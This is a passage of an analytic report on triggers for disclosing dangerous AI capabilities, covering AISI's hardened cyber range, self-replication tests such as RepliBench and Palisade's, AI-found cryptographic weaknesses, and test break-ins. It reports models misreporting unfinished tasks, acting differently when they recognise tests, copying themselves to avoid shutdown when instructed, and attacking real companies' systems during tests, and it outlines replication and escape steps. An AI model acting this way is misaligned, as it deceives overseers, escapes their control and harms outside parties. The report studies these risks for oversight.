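AISI had spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a security firm, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results.

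| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs, so twelve successes do not prove that a model always succeeds. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be chance.

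The models received only an objective. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is close to the second condition in OpenAI's definition, a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both models.

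Several features of the test made the models' task easier than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system to investigate alerts and respond. A network setup error also let the models reach protected parts that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software had no security updates from September onwards.

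The network was also small, with no real users, no old equipment and no cloud services. It is unclear whether this made the network easier or harder to attack than a typical company's, because old and neglected systems often give attackers a way in. Other limits probably made the models look weaker. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

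Because of the setup error, these runs don't show how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. The error matters less for the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. The test is strong evidence that something important changed between Sol and Astra, but much weaker evidence that Astra could break into a well-run company with an alert security team.

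Success rates on Zero Energy also did not separate the leading models the first time AISI used it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Time and cost can still show progress. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 39% of its predecessor's median cost and 36% of its time, so a trigger could use the cost of a successful attack once success is routine. Lower costs also increase the threat directly, because an attacker can afford more targets.

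A dozen runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost only about $2,000, so most of the expense is in building the range. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks leading models could do was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of 8 months. It also reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that projection. At that pace, task length more than doubles in the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy. Testers who want a range to last therefore have to design it for models much better than the ones they can test it on.

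AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it on 17 November, and the results became public two weeks later. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been available for 89 days. The NCSC still used the report to urge organisations to reassess their defences, but the report would have been more useful to those organisations before the release.

### Who chose the test, the threshold and the date

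Critics can fairly object that the developers controlled both warnings. Anthropic decided when to announce Mythos Preview and who could examine it. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose most of the tests, decided whether Astra had met the definition and picked the day of the announcement. A company with this much control could avoid an inconvenient disclosure or make a dramatic one to advertise its product.

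Later evidence largely supports OpenAI's choice of tests. AISI designed Zero Energy itself, and the range showed the same large gap between Sol and Astra as OpenAI's tests had. But AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to run the models without safeguards. It also had not yet tested other companies' models on the range, so a regulator could not use Zero Energy to compare Astra with, for example, Anthropic's latest Mythos model.

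The threshold is harder to defend, because it depends heavily on how "many" and "hardened" are interpreted. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's finding as a reason to keep Astra at High, and few outsiders could have proved it wrong. It chose the more cautious reading, but another company could interpret the same words differently.

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have treated similar models differently. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27%, but Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released Sol with a High rating. The test has only ten scenarios, and Irregular may have changed it between the two measurements. It was also arguably reasonable to treat the later model less strictly, because by then defenders had spent months fixing flaws and comparable models were already available. But if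 a regulator had required disclosure at a fixed score of 25%, both companies would have had to disclose their models' capabilities.

OpenAI's control mattered most in setting the date. It announced the Critical rating only when the safeguards were ready, which reduced the notice given by that rating to two days. Its earlier warning was much more useful, although OpenAI published nothing on 7 August that would let outsiders check it. That warning turned out to be justified, so a rule requiring a firm rating before any warning would have lost 25 days of lead time for no benefit. This supports the approach in Anthropic's policy on biological risk, which treats an inconclusive test like a positive one.

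The value of those days depends on how soon others catch up. Safeguards on a closed model offer no protection against an open-weight model with the same abilities. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and leading models had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps. If they keep pace, defenders have less than about six months between a model like Astra and an equivalent that anyone can run without restrictions.

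A trigger that applies only to new models also misses capabilities that existing models gain after launch. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a ranking by the American consultancy in which Claude Mythos was the only model to complete an attack on a live network. An inexpensive harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, then let other models catch up. Their developers had released nothing new, so neither general benchmarks nor hacking tests run at launch would have given any warning. In its framework, OpenAI promises to reassess its evaluations as such techniques improve, but it sets no timetable.

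General benchmarks would not have solved these problems, although scores on them rose at the same time as hacking ability. AISI regards much of the growth in hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, and Anthropic's general index also jumped with Mythos Preview. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning. A regulator could have concluded from these scores that Astra was unusually capable, but software maintainers would not have known from them to prepare for faster attacks.

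The strongest evidence of a Critical capability is the hardest to publish because it consists largely of working exploits for unfixed flaws. Irregular left out the technical details of its findings for this reason, and both it and OpenAI were reporting the flaws privately to the people who could fix them. A regulator could receive the scores and the number of flaws immediately, and the details once fixes were available.

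It could also require developers to give notice within a few days of the first inconclusive result, so that they don't choose the date themselves. OpenAI announced its August finding the day after reaching it, so such a deadline should be practical.

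## RepliBench and tests of autonomous replication

An AI that can break into computers could also use them to run copies of itself. In the worst case, the copies would keep spreading after the developer had shut the original down, and there would be no single place to switch them all off. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, at the group that became METR, wrote in an early report that once a model can replicate and adapt, it may be much harder to limit what else it can do. A disclosure trigger for this danger therefore has to go off while the model can still do only some of the steps needed to replicate.

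### The steps an AI would have to complete

AISI's *RepliBench*, which describes a set of tests the institute introduced in April 2025, divides the threat model into four capabilities. The AI must be able to obtain its own weights, acquire money or computing power, set itself up on new computers, and persist, which means keeping its access to those computers and staying out of human control for long periods.

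The AI needs all four capabilities to replicate. A model that easily earned money and set up servers perfectly still couldn't do it without getting its weights out of the developer's computers. Failing the tests is therefore more informative than passing them. AISI argues that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that a model that passes them all can.

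The step an AI is worst at no longer blocks replication if someone else does it. For example, a person who wanted the AI to spread could open a bank account for it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the first step, obtaining the weights, is already done. The same test results are therefore less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a closed one, and a disclosure rule could reasonably set a lower threshold for models whose developers plan to release the weights.

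### What RepliBench found

AISI derived the tests by adapting fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. AISI started from a successful replication and split each of the four capabilities into smaller ones until it reached skills it could test. This produced 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks. AISI reports 65 tasks in total in one place and 86 in another.

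In one task, the model signs up for a cloud computing account, which involves simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it sets up a copy of itself on a network of machines, and the copy has to repeat the task. AISI used simulated services where it could, a sensible precaution given that agents in one of its later cyber tests acted against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*.

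AISI tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 when AISI used the hardest version of each. The models did well on tasks with clearly defined interfaces, such as renting suitable machines on a provider's website or making cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the customer identity check that financial services use. They also struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

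These failures may not last. AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since the test. Better image generation could remove an obstacle to replication without raising scores on a programming benchmark.

Some low scores also reflected unwillingness or carelessness. Models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or stopped early despite instructions. Models also sometimes recognise a test and act differently because of it, which makes a low score weaker evidence that they lack the ability. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than the closely related Claude Sonnet 4.5.

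### Why the scores do not multiply

It is tempting to multiply the four scores to get the chance of a full replication. The correct formula is

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

RepliBench tests each skill separately from a fresh start, so it doesn't measure how likely a model is to succeed at one step given that it succeeded at the earlier ones. Suppose a model succeeds at each of the four steps 60% of the time. It could complete all four in anywhere from 0 to 60% of attempts. The rate is 13% if the steps are independent, 60% if the same runs succeed at every step, and zero if every run fails at least one step.

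Retries widen the range further. If a model can try each step three times and the attempts are independent, it completes all four steps about 77% of the time. But while it may be able to retry an account signup without consequence, a failed attempt to get past a company's security may alert the people who can stop it.

The way AISI reports its results matters for the same reason. Its headline figure, pass@10, is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model needs only a 6.7% chance per attempt to reach 50%:

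1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5

If a model barely reaches a pass@10 score of 50% on each of four independent steps, multiplying those scores gives about 6%, while multiplying the single-attempt success rates gives about 1 in 50,000. Neither is a good estimate of the real risk, but a regulator that received only a percentage could not tell whether it was a pass@10 or a single-attempt score. A trigger based on such tests should state the number of attempts.

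The product also leaves out untested steps and alternative routes. An AI that can't pass an identity check might not need a bank account if it can get computing power some other way. RepliBench is therefore more useful for showing which obstacles remain than for estimating a probability.

### The Fudan "red line"

Four months before RepliBench, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B could already replicate. The researchers, from Fudan University in Shanghai, gave each model tools for operating a computer and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10.

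A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy of the model was running at the end and no person had helped. This was an achievement for the models of the time. Some runs took more than 30 steps, and the models had to identify their own components, start the necessary programs and recover from errors. Llama never found a way to do this in three of its trials. In one failed trial, a model shut down the program that was running it.

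However, the setup removed most of the obstacles in the threat model. Each model started in the folder that contained its own files, on a machine with enough computing power to run two copies. It didn't have to obtain its weights or pay for anything, and nobody tried to stop it. The researchers had first got a copy running on a second computer in a local network, but they provided that computer too. They also showed a model copying itself to avoid being shut down, but they had added code instructing it to do so.

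The headline therefore depended on how the researchers defined the red line. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the experiment did not technically meet METR's standard for autonomous replication and adaptation, although the system copied its weights and supporting software and adjusted to errors. The post still considers the result important because such weak models achieved it. It suggests asking what kinds of red line there are and which systems can cross each one.

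The Fudan team's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), argues that earlier evaluations tested separate subtasks, while the team's own test was the first to cover the process from end to end. This is a fair criticism of component tests, since they can't show whether a model can join the steps together, but the Fudan test joined only the easier steps.

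In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated the Fudan team's study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Neither showed an AI replicating for a sustained period past realistic obstacles. The review concluded more broadly that a substantial gap remains between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints, but it based this on tests of models that are now well over a year old.

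General benchmarks would not have predicted this disagreement. Both models in the first Fudan study ranked more than ten places below OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini on BigCodeBench, a programming test, yet OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of replication risk for their own models. A trigger worded as "the model can create a working copy of itself" would have gone off for two models that anyone could already download. It would have been a false alarm if taken as a warning of immediate danger. Nearly two years later, International Business Times' *AI Could Soon Copy Itself Onto Smart TVs or Fridges* (2026) noted that researchers had still not demonstrated a fully rogue AI spreading through real devices.

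### Later results

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at setting up copies and keeping them running. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to replicate.

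*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes a test that combined hacking and copying. Researchers at the safety group Palisade Research told an AI to break into a second machine and install a working model there. They deliberately made the target easy, with one known type of flaw and no defences. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

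| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

The first rate better measures ability, because a refusal shows only that a model won't do something, and further training might change that. The second is closer to what would happen if someone simply asked the model to do the task. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considered the trajectory the new part.

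The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 6 points in the six months before OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both came out in that period, and the success rate in the replication test rose by 65 points from one to the other. Part of the difference arises because a long task that counts only if every step succeeds can go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding after a modest gain at each step. An end-to-end test is therefore sensitive to change, but its score can give little warning before it jumps.

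None of the Claude or GPT models copied itself. They had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model that the researchers had left for them. With Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the copy was worse at this task than the AI that made it. This matters because a population of copies grows only if

attempts per copy × chance of success > 1

before someone shuts the copy down. At Opus 4.6's 81%, two attempts would be enough. But the copies were of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19% of the time when it ran the test itself, so each would need at least six attempts. Against defended systems, the number would presumably be much higher.

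The open-weight models copied themselves. In one demonstration, a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread through a chain of three more machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Again, the researchers had supplied the machines and made each one easy to break into. The demonstration shows that a copy can produce another working copy. RepliBench could not establish this because it scores the parts of the process separately.

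Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the part of the system responsible for copying then found the model's files in only 26%. About 19% ended with a working copy. The largest drop came when one agent handed the work to another, and separate tests of hacking and copying could have missed it.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman looked at much cheaper hardware. They reported that small models could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 completed the full cycle and reached all 8 machines in a simulated network in 4 of 5 trials. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep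 improving at their past rate, though they call this a rough estimate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency and that the setup was engineered to succeed. He is largely right about the main experiment. The simulated devices accepted connections without a login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because it was too large to run on the devices. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge both points and describe the success rate as an upper bound.

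Speed is another obstacle. In a separate experiment, Zhou and Freeman split a model across 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens a second. AISI's smaller budget for a cyber task was 2.5 million tokens. Writing even a tenth of that would take about a week at that speed. Zhou and Freeman accept that such a replicator might take days to double in number. That would give defenders more time, but only if they noticed the replicator.

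Newer models have since overtaken most of those used in these tests. GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, suggests that the break-in step is now a much weaker barrier than it was when AISI made its judgement about real conditions. Zero Energy did not require a model to obtain its own weights or keep copies running afterwards, so the result is weaker evidence about those later steps.

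### Which developers still have a threshold

The two companies whose models improved so quickly in Palisade's test had both already given replication a smaller role in their policies. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required ASL-3 safeguards for a model capable of various precursors to replication (Anthropic, 2023). Version 2.0, in October 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Version 3.0 removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether. That version took effect on 24 February 2026, the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

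OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication as a Research Category, an area that could pose severe risks but doesn't yet meet the company's criteria for a Tracked Category. Only Tracked Categories affect whether OpenAI can release a model. To qualify as one, a capability must pose a danger that is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and tests for its Research Categories.

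Anthropic's reasons are less clear. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong critique of version 2.0, complained that the company had not explained the change. Of the company policies METR compared in 2025, only Magic's named replication as a threat.

There is a reasonable case for dropping the threshold, since replication harms nobody by itself and an AI that could manage it would probably be good enough at hacking or research to cross another threshold first. But Palisade's results give some reason to doubt that a hacking test can stand in for a replication test. Qwen3.6-35B gained full control of the target in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 13%, while Qwen3.6-27B gained control in 58% and produced a copy in 33%. The samples are small, but a hacking test would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for replication.

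Some researchers still test for replication separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a new scenario in which an automated process regularly scales down the services an AI is running, to see whether the AI responds by replicating. This tests whether a model tries to replicate (its propensity) as well as whether it can. A trigger based on propensity would need to specify replication without permission or against a limit, because starting extra copies of a program is also a normal way to keep an online service running.

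Because the tests are immature, developers have good reason not to halt a release over a replication score, but less reason to withhold the results. A developer could report when a model first passes each of the four groups of tests, which obstacles still block it, and the results of an end-to-end run on defended machines. For a closed model, a pass in the first group would be the most urgent to report, because a model that can take its own weights may no longer need the developer's computers for the tasks in the other three.

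## The 2026 cryptography findings and test break-ins

The thresholds for biology, hacking and replication are based on dangers that people identified in advance. In the second half of 2026, AI developers made two sets of disclosures that were prompted by events instead. They disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, and that models under test had broken into real companies' computers. No published benchmark score or capability threshold seems to have required either set of disclosures.

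### What the models found

Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secrets online. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. Two older families, RSA and elliptic curves, protect most internet traffic. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved post-quantum replacements. Two, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

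The first public findings came on 28 July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model took about 60 hours to develop and verify the HAWK result. The attack reduced the estimated work needed to recover a key in HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, but the larger versions remained impractical to attack. Neither finding affected a system in use.

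On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems of the type that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The other three papers increased confidence in a slower alternative.

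The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day. The group is a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. It explained that the attack matters for how security grows with size, which is easiest to see by comparing two costs:

exponential attack: 2^(a × n)

new attack: 2^(b × (log₂ n)²)

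Here n is the size of each building block in the scheme, the number of blocks is fixed, and a and b are constants. Doubling n from 256 to 512 doubles the exponent for the exponential attack but raises it by only 27% for the new attack, because (log₂ n)² rises from 64 to 81. Larger blocks therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get stronger by adding blocks. At that size, the new attack is far slower than previously known attacks, which are themselves impractical. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. NIST (2026) also said on 3 December that it remained confident in the new standards.

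### Who learned what, and when

A separate set of findings has not been published. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA listed methods to remove in its guidance but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them.

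Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had "promptly" told the government and consulted it on what to publish. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

The private discussions had begun much earlier. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dates them to the summer and says Google was also involved, to a lesser extent.

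| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | NSA and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Companies were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption |
| 28 July | The public | Attacks on HAWK and weakened AES |
| 16 November | US government and some cryptographers | Drafts of the lattice papers |
| 30 November | The public | The lattice papers and the panel's assessment |
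| 2 December | The public | Companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography in use |
| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had found them in unreleased models' tests |

The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Withholding the methods protects everyone who still uses the affected systems, but without the dates, outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies reported them or how much notice the government had.

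Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic paused its cryptography research in October and Google in November, both at the NSA's request, and that OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied. If Reuters' sources are right, the government knew enough to ask for a pause at least a month before it warned the public.

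In this case a duty to disclose led to a duty to stop, though disclosure is supposed to be the lighter burden. The NSA has also proposed security clearances for researchers and a first look at their findings. Companies that expect a report to halt their work have a reason not to look for weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. After the July findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there was hardly a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already choosing new ones.

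### Whether any threshold applied

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is the nearest candidate, but it describes attacks on hardened systems. Finding a weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption method might not meet it, particularly if exploiting the weakness would take enormous computing power. The threshold also stopped being useful as a warning once Astra reached it, because a later model with a new code-breaking ability would get the same rating.

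General benchmarks were no better placed. Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath had left that test almost no room to register further progress in mathematics.

Code-breaking was, however, a danger people had anticipated. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time. Targeted testing therefore found the weaknesses. The companies had published no threshold for how serious a result had to be before they reported it, so they decided case by case.

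### Mathematical breakthroughs as a warning

Two famous results in mathematics and computer science came shortly before the public warning. On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI-found refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. On 20 November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

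Such results are a general measure of ability, and unlike a benchmark they have no ceiling. They also bear on cryptography in a way that a programming score doesn't. Nobody has proved that the problems behind RSA or elliptic curves are hard. People trust them mainly because capable mathematicians have looked for fast solutions for decades and failed. How much that failure is worth depends on how good the searchers were:

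P(weakness exists, given none found) = w(1 − d) / (w(1 − d) + 1 − w)

where w is the chance of a weakness before anyone looked and d is the chance that the search would have found it. Suppose w is 20%. If d is 90%, the failed search reduces the chance of a weakness to about 2%. If d is only 50%, the chance is still 11%. An AI that quickly finds what experts missed is a reason to lower d, and so to trust every unproven system less, including ones the AI has never examined.

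By this reasoning, the refutation was a much better warning than the proof. Computer scientists had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis partly because nobody could find a faster algorithm, and the refutation showed that one existed. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it showed great ability but overturned no assumption about what is hard. The refutation also affected cryptography directly. The Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions that researchers had already used it to devise slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, and these attacks need no quantum computer. However, those attacks target the type of mathematics behind the new standards, while the December warning was about older systems.

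As advance notice, the mathematical results came late:

| Public signal in 2026 | Date | Days before the 2 December warning | Pointed to cryptography? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's jump on Anthropic's general index | 7 April | 239 | No |
| Attacks on HAWK and weakened AES | 28 July | 127 | Yes |
| Astra's Critical rating | 1 September | 92 | No |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | 26 October | 37 | Indirectly |
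| Riemann hypothesis proved | 20 November | 12 | No |

The government was already talking to the companies before either mathematical result, so neither was its first warning. For the public, the July findings gave more than three times as much notice as the refutation, and they identified the field. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, flagged the future risk at the time. The signal before July was a general one, the same model's jump on Anthropic's index 16 weeks earlier. A rule that required developers to look for unlisted abilities after such a jump could have prompted the cryptographic tests in April, though nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the jump did prompt them.

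A general warning does not identify a specific danger or a response to it. A bank's head of security who read about the Riemann hypothesis in November could not have known which of the bank's systems to change. The warning could even have misled them, because if AI is suddenly good at mathematics, there is reason to leave the old encryption methods quickly, but also to distrust the new ones, whose mathematics people have studied for less time. Only the review panel's analysis of one particular attack showed that organisations should keep switching to the new methods.

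The December notice had the opposite defect. It prescribed an action without naming the danger, so outsiders tried to infer it. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the list of methods to remove that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who confirmed that the government or the companies had briefed Cloudflare on something and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the advisories. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collects these reactions and warns that a panicked migration would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down. He also notes that NIST's statement seems to address only the published lattice work.

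The lattice papers caused more alarm than they deserved. Rumours had circulated the weekend before that a laboratory had broken widely used encryption, and many readers took the papers to be that discovery. Valsorda called the result completely theoretical. He found it somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that the companies had examined the new standards and found nothing worse.

A vague warning is still more useful in cryptography than in most fields, because switching to new encryption takes years. An executive order in June had given US agencies until 2035 to complete the switch, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own by mid-2027. Adversaries also store encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, and changing the encryption doesn't protect what they have already collected. A few extra months of notice can therefore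 keep some secrets safe, even if nobody yet knows which method will fail.

The response to a general warning also depends on who receives it. Project leaders can order tests in every field that relies on unproven mathematics, and a regulator can ask for the results. Neither step requires knowing the danger in advance. The public can do very little with the same information. A duty to publish a notice after every major mathematical result would have produced two notices in 25 days, neither containing advice to replace an elliptic curve.

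### Break-ins during tests

The second set of disclosures concerned what models did during hacking tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no evidence in the four cases that the models had tried to conceal their actions, but still judged the conduct misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

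Other developers had similar incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the intrusion. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed Gemini also broke into three companies.

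None of these events required a new ability, since breaking into computers was the skill the developers were testing. An automatic grader that checks only whether a model reached its goal might count an attack on a stranger's computers as a success, in which case the score would rise or stay the same.

The number of incidents depends on more than the model:

expected incidents = test runs × chance of an open connection × chance that the model attacks a real system

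Suppose a developer runs 20,000 tests, and one in 2,000 has an accidental route to the internet. If the model attacks something real in 30% of those, the developer should expect three incidents. With the same model, doubling the number of tests would double the expected incidents, and better isolation could reduce them almost to zero. A capability score is relevant only to the 30% rate, which also depends partly on whether the model stops when it sees signs that the target is real.

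The owner of the system needs to know about the break-in to repair the system and find out what the model reached. Other developers can use the news to check their own test environments for the same fault. A regulator learns that a developer's containment failed, which matters more as models become more capable. A notice that the model had scored 80% on a hacking benchmark would have given them none of this information.

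The incidents are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary work, because the testers had asked for hacking and had said that the targets were simulated. But a careful human tester who noticed signs of a real company's network would stop and ask. Failing to do so is a fault in the model as well as in the set-up, and a developer that reported only the configuration error would leave out part of the cause.

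An incident trigger is comparatively easy to define. There is usually a record of whether a model entered an outsider's system without permission, and the outsider may have logs that confirm it. Legal deadlines for incident reports can run from the day the developer finds out. The trigger's weakness is that the first victim gets no warning, so the notice can only help prevent later incidents.

### Dangers missing from the list

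The two sets of disclosures show different gaps in a fixed list of dangers. Cyber-offence was already on the list, but its thresholds described attacks on computers and software, and the cryptographic weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. Adding code-breaking now would cover those weaknesses but not other dangers the list omits. A broader condition, based on consequences, would require developers to report any finding, in any field, that weakens a system many people rely on. "Many" and "weakens" would need definitions, or developers would either report every minor flaw or decide for themselves what was serious. The July attack on HAWK would be hard to classify under this condition, because it affected no system in use but turned out to be the most useful public warning of the year.

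A longer list of abilities would not have covered the break-ins, because the ability involved was already on the list. A disclosure rule would need a separate condition for conduct, such as any unauthorised action outside a test environment. That condition would need to apply to both old and new models, whatever their scores.

Both conditions depend on someone noticing what a model can do. If a model has an ability that nobody has tried to use, a trigger based on discoveries will not go off until somebody tries it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked developers to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. With such reports, regulators would be able to tell whether a lack of bad news reflects a thorough search or no search at all.

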